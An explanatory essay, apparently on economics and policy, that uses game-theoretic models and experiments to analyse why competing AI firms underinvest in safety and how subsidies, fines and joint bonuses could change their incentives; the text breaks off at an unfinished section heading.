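# Designing payments and penalties that make competing AI firms invest in safety

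## Why competing AI firms underinvest in safety

Companies that build advanced AI compete to be first with stronger systems, and each decides how much to spend on keeping those systems from causing harm. Many economists who have modelled this competition find that each company spends less on safety than all of them would choose if they decided together. A government, a funder or the companies themselves can try to close this gap with subsidies and bonuses for safety work, taxes and fines for neglecting it, and liability for damage. Whether any of these works depends on why companies underspend.

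Safety investment is the money, compute (chips, data centres and electricity), staff or time a firm spends on making its AI less likely to cause harm, giving up some speed or profit to do so. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and researching why models misbehave. A firm cuts corners when it takes a cheaper or faster course instead. Firms will do some safety work unprompted because customers dislike unreliable products, but it is harder to get them to do the work that doesn't pay for itself.

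### What safety costs a firm

The trade-off is clearest in compute. A frontier lab (a firm that builds the most capable models) can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models these uses as three shares that must add up to one. In its illustrative baseline, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, leaving 45 percent for customers. Doubling the safety share would take five percentage points from work that brings in revenue or keeps the lab ahead.

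Safety testing also takes time. A firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI gave its safety testers days with new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023. Competition also puts pressure on written commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented the change as part of an industry-wide loosening in the race to be first. These press accounts of single decisions illustrate what firms give up when they hurry, but they can't establish what either firm would have done without rivals.

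### The prize and the hazard

Two forces push a firm's safety spending below the level that all the firms would choose together.

One reason AI firms underinvest in safety is the reward for being ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) traces this reward to several sources. An early product attracts users, whose prompts and corrections improve the model, which attracts more users. A lab with better models can use them to write code and speed up work on the next model. Customers who have built their routines around one system also find it hard to switch. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in spending on scaling AI over five years, which labs will have to earn back by outpacing competitors.

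The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: the part of the disaster risk created by one firm that falls on its rivals and the public. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Suppose a test costs a firm $2 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would cost that firm $1 billion, each of its two rivals $1 billion, and the public $10 billion. The test is worth only $1 million to the firm, so the firm skips it. But it is worth $3 million to the three firms together, so they would all gain by splitting its cost equally. Including the public, it is worth $13 million.

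Gan measures the gap between what one lab does and what would maximise the labs' joint payoff. This measure leaves out the public's losses. Choi and colleagues add a second gap, between the harm to society and the share of that harm the firm must pay for through liability. Firms that cooperated perfectly would close the first gap but could leave the second large.

Drug makers also race to market, but they rarely compete by cutting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability, reputation and insurance, which together make a company lose money when its drug is unsafe. AI developers face much weaker versions of all these. Customers struggle to judge a model's safety, and firms rarely pay for harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

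Gan uses a model of three labs to try to estimate which matters more, the contest for the prize or the hazard externality. In his main scenario, racing labs run a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, against about 4 percent if one common rule set the pace for all three. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90 percent of that difference. But the share depends on the order of removal, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times the weight relative to the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent in a milder scenario where full speed carries a 25 percent risk. I would not rely heavily on these figures, and Gan himself calls the scenario illustrative. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research and then fitted the strength of the contest to produce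 that behaviour, so the contest is credited with whatever impatience and the hazard externality don't explain.

### A two-firm example

The table shows how the two forces combine. Two firms, A and B, each choose once whether to be safe or unsafe (cutting corners). The numbers are illustrative profits in arbitrary units, after subtracting each firm's own expected loss from a disaster. A's profit comes first in each cell.

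| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 40, 40 | 5, 52 |
| **A is unsafe** | 52, 5 | 25, 25 |

If B is safe, A earns 40 by being safe and 52 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 5 by being safe and 25 by cutting corners. Cutting corners is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms cut corners and each earns 25, though each would have earned 40 if both had been safe.

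That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its choice alone. If one firm became safe by itself, its payoff would drop from 25 to 5. No other cell is a Nash equilibrium. If both firms are safe, either gains 12 by becoming unsafe, and if only one is safe, it gains 20 by becoming unsafe too.

In the table, when A abandons safety and B does not, A gains 12 and B loses 35. The waste arises because A ignores B's loss, which comes partly from business moving to A and partly from the added danger of A's product.

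This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the payoffs that define it, from highest to lowest: defecting alone (52 here), cooperating together (40), defecting together (25) and cooperating alone (5). Each firm needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it gains by cutting corners. A promise from B to be safe doesn't help, since A gains by cutting corners even if it believes the promise. Taking turns at being the unsafe firm would average 28.5 each, less than the 40 each gets when both are safe.

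Journalists already describe the AI industry as being in a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), written amid that summer's calls for a coordinated slowdown. Real AI races may not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and different payoffs call for different remedies.

### The first formal model

The payoffs in the table are assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derived the temptation to cut corners from the race itself. Much of the formal work on AI races starts from this report, which *AI and Society* published in 2016.

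In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

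Start with the case where nobody knows any team's capability, their own included. All teams then settle on the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team shaves its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. Against this, its AI is now riskier by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

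*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams means less safety, and the derivation shows why. A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so it gives little weight to the danger of its own AI, while the advantage from shaving safety stays as large as before.

If every team can see all teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must drop its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*, where overtaking stops being worthwhile for the runner-up, so a narrower lead makes the winner less safe.

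Setting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 in the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the hostility between teams, *e*, cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent when there are five teams with no information. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because only the weak ones take risks and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. At *μ* = 10, where skill matters far more than corner-cutting, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

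These results all follow from the assumptions and are not backed by data. A different kind of model gives some support to the result about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of those resources go to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." That would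 explain why some executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

Competition can also increase safety investment. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that rivalry among firms building products on a shared model generally raises their safety investment above the level that would maximise industry profit, while the model's provider may underinvest.

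The result about information looks less secure. Later models let firms choose more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any date and react to each other, and restraint is harder to sustain when their capabilities are hidden.

### Changing the game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics in which a designer starts from the outcome it wants, then sets rules and payments that lead self-interested players to choose actions that produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) awarded the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for laying the field's foundations. Much of the theory deals with a problem that will arise in any AI scheme: the players know things the designer doesn't, and may use that knowledge to their advantage. A lab knows far better than any ministry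 what a month of extra testing would cost it, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate that cost if a subsidy depends on it.

Several kinds of body could design the payments and penalties. A government can tax and fine as well as pay, and within its borders it can bind firms that would rather stay out. A funder, such as a foundation, can only make offers, which a firm will refuse if they cost more than they bring in. A cloud supplier, which rents compute to many developers, can attach safety conditions or discounts to its contracts, but it loses business if customers can rent the same chips elsewhere on easier terms. The firms can also act jointly, for instance by each posting a deposit that it forfeits if it cuts corners. They know the technology best, but their agreement doesn't bind newcomers who haven't signed it, and they aim to maximise their own profits without counting the risk to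 the public.

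## Working out which game the firms are in

Before choosing a payment, a designer needs to know which game the firms are in, because a payment that is essential in one game can be wasted in another. If cutting corners is each firm's dominant strategy, the designer has to change what firms earn. If each firm would act safely as long as it trusted its rivals to do the same, a credible assurance about those rivals may be enough, and may cost far less. If safety is already profitable, a subsidy is non-additional, meaning that the firm would have invested in safety without it.

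### Two gains to estimate

A firm's gain from cutting corners is its payoff from the unsafe choice minus its payoff from the safe one. A designer estimates this gain twice, first assuming the rival is safe and then assuming the rival cuts corners. The signs of the two estimates determine which game the firms are in.

| Gain if the rival is safe | Gain if the rival is unsafe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
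| Positive | Positive | Cutting corners is the dominant strategy |
| Negative | Positive | Coordination game: both safe and both unsafe are Nash equilibria |
| Negative | Negative | Safety is the dominant strategy |
| Positive | Negative | Each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival |

The two-firm example in the previous section has gains of 12 and 20, so it belongs in the top row.

A market with the same technology and customers can fall in different rows, depending on how much of an accident's cost falls on the firm. Suppose two firms can each skip a three-month safety test. Skipping wins a firm customers worth $200 million if its rival runs the test, and prevents a loss of customers worth $300 million if its rival skips it too. Skipping also adds a 1 percent chance of an accident. If the accident would cost the firm $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so the net gains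 from skipping are $100 million and $200 million, and both firms skip the test. If it would cost $25 billion, the net gains are −$50 million and $50 million, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. At $40 billion, both net gains are negative, and both firms run the test unprompted.

When both gains are positive, the designer also needs to compare the firms' earnings when both are safe with their earnings when both are unsafe. If they earn more when both are safe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a rule that bound them both. If they earn more when both are unsafe, they have no shared interest in safety, and the only reason to intervene is harm to other people.

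The designer has to repeat these estimates for every firm, because their signs may differ between a leader and a laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states and finds a range of payoffs in which the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, prefers to race. The paper calls this outcome subversion. If firms were in that position, a payment to the leader would reward a choice it would make anyway, and only a payment or penalty aimed at the laggard could change anything.

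### Deciding when to release

Choi and colleagues work out what a firm gains by releasing a product early and what it gains by waiting. Two firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now or test it for one period before releasing it. An early release loses money on average in the first period, because the expected liability exceeds the expected profit. But a firm that releases first, and whose product proves safe, keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

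In the simplest version of the model, testing catches every unsafe product. *E*ₛ is the expected first-period profit, which is negative, and *E*ₚ is the expected value of the head start. If the rival waits, a firm gains *E*ₛ + *E*ₚ by releasing early. If the rival also releases early, the gain is *E*ₛ/2 + *E*ₚ, because the firms split the market and each bears half of the first-period loss. Early release is therefore more attractive when the rival also releases early.

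To see how the game changes, suppose each product has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs its maker five times what a monopolist would earn from a safe one in a period. In units of that monopoly profit, *E*ₛ is 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If the two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are safe is 0.72. If profits in both periods also count equally, *E*ₚ is 0.72 times the amount by which the first mover's market share exceeds one half.

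| First mover's share | Gain from early release if the rival waits | Gain if the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.128 | −0.028 | Both wait |
| 70% | −0.056 | 0.044 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.116 | Both release early |

If the first mover takes 70 percent of the market, each firm expects a payoff of 0.44 if both wait and 0.34 if both release early. They might still release early because each fears that the other will, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A reliable promise from the rival to wait would prevent this. At 80 percent the same promise would not help, because each firm gains by releasing early even if it is certain that the rival will wait. The two cases differ by ten percentage points of market share, and nobody can forecast a first mover's share in a new AI market that precisely.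 A designer should therefore expect to identify a range of possible games.

Choi and colleagues also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. The first mover benefits from its head start when it faces a competitor in the second period. Similar technologies make that more likely, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too.

Similar technology can also produce the opposite problem. When testing is weak and products share the same flaws, a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Both firms may then delay release, or one may release while the other watches (the bottom row of the first table). Fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit. A designer who assumed a race and paid both firms to delay would be paying them to do what they already preferred.

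### A race run over many rounds

Choosing a release date is a single decision, but firms choose repeatedly how careful to be while they develop a system. The Anh Han and co-authors modelled these repeated choices in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), and much later work on AI races builds on their model.

In each round a safe firm advances one step and an unsafe firm advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The firms share a per-round benefit, such as revenue from current products, in proportion to their speed, and a safe firm pays for its precautions. The first firm to complete the required number of steps wins a final prize, which firms split if they tie. A firm that is unsafe in every round has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

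If the prize is far larger than the per-round benefit, a little algebra is enough to find the boundaries between the games. Spread the prize over the length of the race and set the payoff of each of two safe firms to 1 per round. Two unsafe firms also get half the prize each, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*s*. An unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2(1 − *p*)*s*, while the safe firm earns nothing. Two firms are therefore better off both safe than both unsafe when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, which means

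*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That condition describes what the firms would like, and what they actually do depends on risk dominance. Suppose a firm has no idea what its rival will do and treats safe and unsafe as equally likely. The choice that pays more on average under that assumption is risk-dominant. In a coordination game, where either outcome can sustain itself, firms that can't reassure one another tend toward the risk-dominant choice. A safe firm's two possible payoffs add up to 1 and an unsafe firm's add up to 3(1 − *p*)*s*, so safety is risk-dominant when

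*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a firm 50 percent faster, *s* is 1.5 and the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. When the probability of disaster is above 0.78, firms tend toward safety without help. When it is below 0.33 they cut corners, but each of them also earns more that way than it would if both were safe, so forcing them to slow down would make both worse off. In between, firms cut corners even though both would earn more by being safe. This is why Han and co-authors' analysis calls for intervention only in the middle region, and why they warned against regulating every race alike. (A later version of their model adds rewards and punishments.)

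The middle region contains two games. A firm gains by cutting corners against a safe rival when 2(1 − *p*)*s* exceeds 1, which at *s* = 1.5 means *p* below 0.67. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.67, and in a coordination game whose unsafe outcome is risk-dominant when *p* is between 0.67 and 0.78. A designer who knows only that a race falls in the middle region can't tell whether assurance would be enough.

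The model includes only the racers' own payoffs, so if a disaster also hurts the public, the lower boundary is too high for setting policy. Two firms might each gain from a race with a 20 percent chance of disaster, while everyone else would pay to stop it.

### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe in every round, after seeing the rival's previous choices and position. A safe choice advanced the player by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. When they chose differently, the unsafe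 player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

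The two-gain procedure also works here if players must commit to always being safe or always being unsafe. Over nine rounds, two safe players expect 9 + 50 = 59 units each. If only one player is safe, that player expects 5.4 units, and the unsafe player expects 121.6 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Two unsafe players expect 68 units each, multiplied by the same chance. Being unsafe is therefore dominant when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, and being safe is dominant when it is above 0.921. Between those values, both players being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria.

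| Maximum risk | Gain against an always-safe rival | Gain against an always-unsafe rival | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.4 | 55.8 | 64% |
| 60% | −10.4 | 21.8 | 56% |
| 90% | −46.8 | 1.4 | 56% |

The players responded much less to risk than these gains would suggest. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, also didn't predict how often they cut corners. The 10 percent group played somewhat less safely, but the researchers added it later and drew it from a different population. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other traits, the differences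 between the three groups are no longer statistically clear.

A likely reason for so much unsafe play at 90 percent is that players didn't have to commit to one course. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the race and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. A player who does this can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. So the thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921 describe a choice that players didn't really face. A designer could make the same mistake with firms by estimating the gain from abandoning safety altogether but overlooking the gain from trimming it slightly, which tempts the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

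The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. When a player had just been safe, the odds that they would cut corners next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han searched for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

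In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in races with two to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. The seven models had no common way of playing. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to rivals and to being behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Supplying correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices could change how a model played under the same rules. If a regulator used language models to simulate a race between AI labs, the results would therefore depend partly on the wording of the prompt.

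Neither experiment shows which game real firms are in. The human players were individuals competing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, without boards, investors or regulators. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game leaves out the hazard externality. Every player in both experiments had a rival, so neither can show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. But people in the human experiment who saw a competitor cut corners often did the same, which is a reason to take reactions to rivals seriously.

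### When firms can watch and respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh published a model of when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at the smaller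 rate *β* as its rival's rises.

The result depends on how the hazard, or rate of disaster, compares with the growth that firms give up by slowing down. If both firms keep pace with safety, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its own slower progress costs it *α* per unit while its rival's slower progress gives back *β*. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as one constant hazard, *λ*, that would make racing worth exactly as much as the real, changing hazard does. They find three regions:

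- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is an equilibrium. The danger is too small to justify slowing down, even together.
- When *λ* lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm would rather slow down for a while than race nonstop, even against a rival that never slows.

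In one of the paper's numerical examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. If a firm's starting profit rate is set to 1, two evenly matched firms earn 0.40 each if both pace and 0.34 each if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The race can therefore persist even though slowing down alone would cost the firm only 1.5 percent of its payoff, and a small payment could be enough to make it slow down.

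Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper from 1 to 0.2, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up much less growth. A funder could therefore make restraint easier by paying for safety research that every firm can use. This may not be enough by itself, because a racing equilibrium can survive however close *g* comes to the maximum speed if the hazard rises steadily with distance.

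Pacing also becomes harder if firms start late. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may pause until it does. But if the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because pausing would mean waiting a long time in a dangerous position and losing a lot of growth.

The threat of a race can sustain pacing if each firm will race as soon as it sees the other depart from the agreed speed. Hidden capabilities weaken this threat by delaying the response. If rivals can't see a new model until a time *L* after a firm builds it, the firm can race in secret for that long while its rival is still pacing, and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* at one half, a six-month lag gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Once the rival responds, both firms run at top speed, so the lead is permanent. In the middle region, pacing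 therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the lag.

A payoff table for a single decision can make a race look more hopeless than it is. Cutting corners may be the dominant choice in any one month but still a bad plan over several years, if the rival will notice and respond. The designer needs to find out both what firms earn and how quickly they learn what their rivals are doing.

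The model is a limited guide to safety spending. Its threshold moves by itself, so the firms choose only how fast to go and can't pay for more safety. The model also has only two firms, with identical profit functions. With ten firms of different sizes, it would be harder to work out which one had gone too fast and whether a retaliatory race would be worth starting.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

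Some scholars reject the usual description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues trace this objection to Katzke and Futerman and to Young, who call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game. Their main reason is that an AI catastrophe would hit the firm or country that caused it along with everyone else.

A short calculation gives the argument its force. Let *W* be the value to a firm of winning the race, *D* its own loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the winner's system causes one. If nobody races, everyone gets 0. Starting a race while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is positive only if

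*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is as bad for the firm as winning is good, racing is worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe, *p*, reaches 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a firm prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. If the rival is already racing, the firm still races, because in this simple version joining in adds a chance of winning without raising *p*. The gain from racing is therefore negative when the rival holds back and positive when the rival races, which makes this a coordination game.

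Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a richer model of two states, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on their reading of expert surveys that vary widely. If losing control would do enough harm, racing is no longer the only stable outcome. The outcome may then depend on whether the states trust each other, and if the harm would be greater still, both may prefer to pause whatever the other does. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

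The critics are right that rivalry alone doesn't make a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is weaker when applied to firms, because it depends on *D* being large compared with *W*. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it cares only about profit, its loss in a catastrophe may be no larger than the prize. The threshold is then 50 percent or higher, and few executives would estimate the risk to be that high. The argument works better for people who run AI companies and fear for their own lives. A designer would have to judge whether profit or that fear drives the firm's decisions.

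The calculation also treats the choice as one between racing and not racing, but most safety decisions are much smaller. Suppose skipping a month of tests adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and 2 percentage points to the firm's chance of winning. Even if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the added danger lowers the firm's expected payoff by about 0.01*W*, while the better chance of winning raises it by about 0.02*W*. The firm therefore skips the tests, and if the numbers are similar whatever its rival does, skipping is dominant. A company could sincerely support a joint pause on superintelligence and still cut its testing time every quarter, so the same companies can be in a coordination game over one decision and a prisoner's dilemma over another.

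For the payments in this field, which mostly concern testing time, staff and compute, I find the prisoner's dilemma the safer starting assumption. A designer who assumes a prisoner's dilemma when the firms are really in a coordination game will pay more than necessary. But if the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and the designer relies on assurance alone, each firm will cut corners despite the assurance.

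## Testing whether a payment changes the dominant strategy

When cutting corners is each firm's dominant strategy, a payment for safety helps only if it makes safety the better choice for the firm. The size of the payment is a poor guide to whether it will. In the two-firm example, paying each firm 13 on the right terms makes both choose safety, but a designer can also pay each firm 30 without changing what either one does.

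### The condition

For a given choice by the rival, the payment difference is what the designer pays a firm if it is safe minus what it pays the firm if it is unsafe. Safety is the firm's dominant strategy exactly when, for every choice the rival could make, the payment difference exceeds the firm's gain from cutting corners.

The proof takes two lines. Let *u* be the firm's payoff before any payment, *t* the payment and *r* the rival's choice. The firm does better by being safe when

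*u*(safe, *r*) + *t*(safe, *r*) > *u*(unsafe, *r*) + *t*(unsafe, *r*),

which rearranges to

*t*(safe, *r*) − *t*(unsafe, *r*) > *u*(unsafe, *r*) − *u*(safe, *r*).

The left side is the payment difference, and the right side is the gain from cutting corners. If the inequality holds for every *r*, the safe choice is best whatever the rival does. If it fails for even one *r*, the firm does at least as well by cutting corners against that choice, so safety isn't dominant.

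In the example, a firm gains 12 from being unsafe if its rival is safe and 20 if its rival is unsafe. A payment for being safe that doesn't depend on the rival's choice must therefore exceed 20 to make safety the dominant strategy. Only the difference between the firm's payoffs from being safe and being unsafe matters, so a fine for being unsafe can have the same effect as a payment for being safe.

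Real firms have many ways to cut corners, and the payment has to make every one of them unprofitable. In the race game from the previous section, unsafe play dominates within each round, as Pham and colleagues point out, because it earns 1.4 units more whatever the rival does. A payment of 1.5 units per safe round would cover that difference but not the gains from unsafe play over the whole race. In the lowest-risk version, always being unsafe gains at least 50 units, while the payments for nine safe rounds total 13.5. In the highest-risk version, a single unsafe round against a safe rival gains about 40 units and would forfeit only one payment of 1.5.

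### Simple payments in the two-firm example

The table shows what a firm earns, including the payment, from each choice.

| Payment to each firm | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe | Outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe 40, unsafe 52 | Safe 5, unsafe 25 | Both unsafe | 0 |
| 30 whatever it does | Safe 70, unsafe 82 | Safe 35, unsafe 55 | Both unsafe | 60 |
| 10 if it is safe | Safe 50, unsafe 52 | Safe 15, unsafe 25 | Both unsafe | 0 |
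| 15 if it is safe | Safe 55, unsafe 52 | Safe 20, unsafe 25 | Both safe, or both unsafe | 30 or 0 |
| 21 if it is safe | Safe 61, unsafe 52 | Safe 26, unsafe 25 | Both safe | 42 |

The grant of 30 makes both firms richer and leaves both gains unchanged. It could help a firm that wanted to be safe and couldn't raise the money, but the example assumes that each firm can afford either choice.

A payment of 10 covers most of what a firm gains by skipping safety against a safe rival, but it doesn't change the firm's dominant strategy. The threshold is sharp because each firm must either invest in safety or not. If firms can adjust how much they invest, a small subsidy may increase safety slightly. In Tsoy's model, where investment can vary by degrees, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at the regulator's expense.

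With a payment of 15, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which a firm prefers to be safe if it is confident enough that its rival will be. If the rival is safe with probability *q*, the expected gain from cutting corners is 20 − 8*q*, and the payment exceeds that only when *q* is above 62.5 percent. If firms copy a rival's corner-cutting, as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment often did, a payment of 15 introduced in the middle of a race would probably leave both firms unsafe.

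A payment of 21 doesn't require such confidence, but it is expensive. The designer spends 42 to get the firms to an outcome they would have chosen together, so it may be worth looking for something cheaper.

### Why a joint bonus can fail

A joint bonus, which the firms receive only if both are safe, can make mutual safety an equilibrium, but it can't stop mutual corner-cutting from being one too. Suppose the bonus is 13 each. If B is safe, A earns 53 by being safe and 52 by cutting corners, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium. But if B cuts corners, A can't get the bonus, so it earns 5 by being safe and 25 by cutting corners, as it would without the bonus. Those two numbers don't depend on the size of the bonus, so mutual corner-cutting remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is.

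A larger bonus does reduce the confidence that each firm needs in the other. With a joint bonus of *J*, a firm prefers safety when the probability that its rival is safe exceeds

20 / (*J* + 8).

The threshold is 95 percent at a bonus of 13, 50 percent at 32 and 20 percent at 92. Lowering it to 50 percent would cost 64 if both firms were safe, whereas 42 is enough to make safety the dominant strategy. A joint bonus therefore makes sense mainly for firms that already trust each other, or that can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

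*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses a scheme similar to the joint bonus but stronger, in which an offer takes effect only if everyone accepts it. One example is a takeover bid that lapses unless every shareholder sells. Suppose A and B could sign enforceable contracts to be safe, and either firm's refusal released the other. A firm that refused would then expect to earn 25 in an unsafe race, rather than the 52 it would earn against a safe rival, because its rival would no longer be bound to stay safe. Each firm would earn 40 if both signed, so both could sign without any payment. A joint bonus does not have this effect, because the firms choose before anyone knows whether they have earned it.

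### Promises the designer never has to keep

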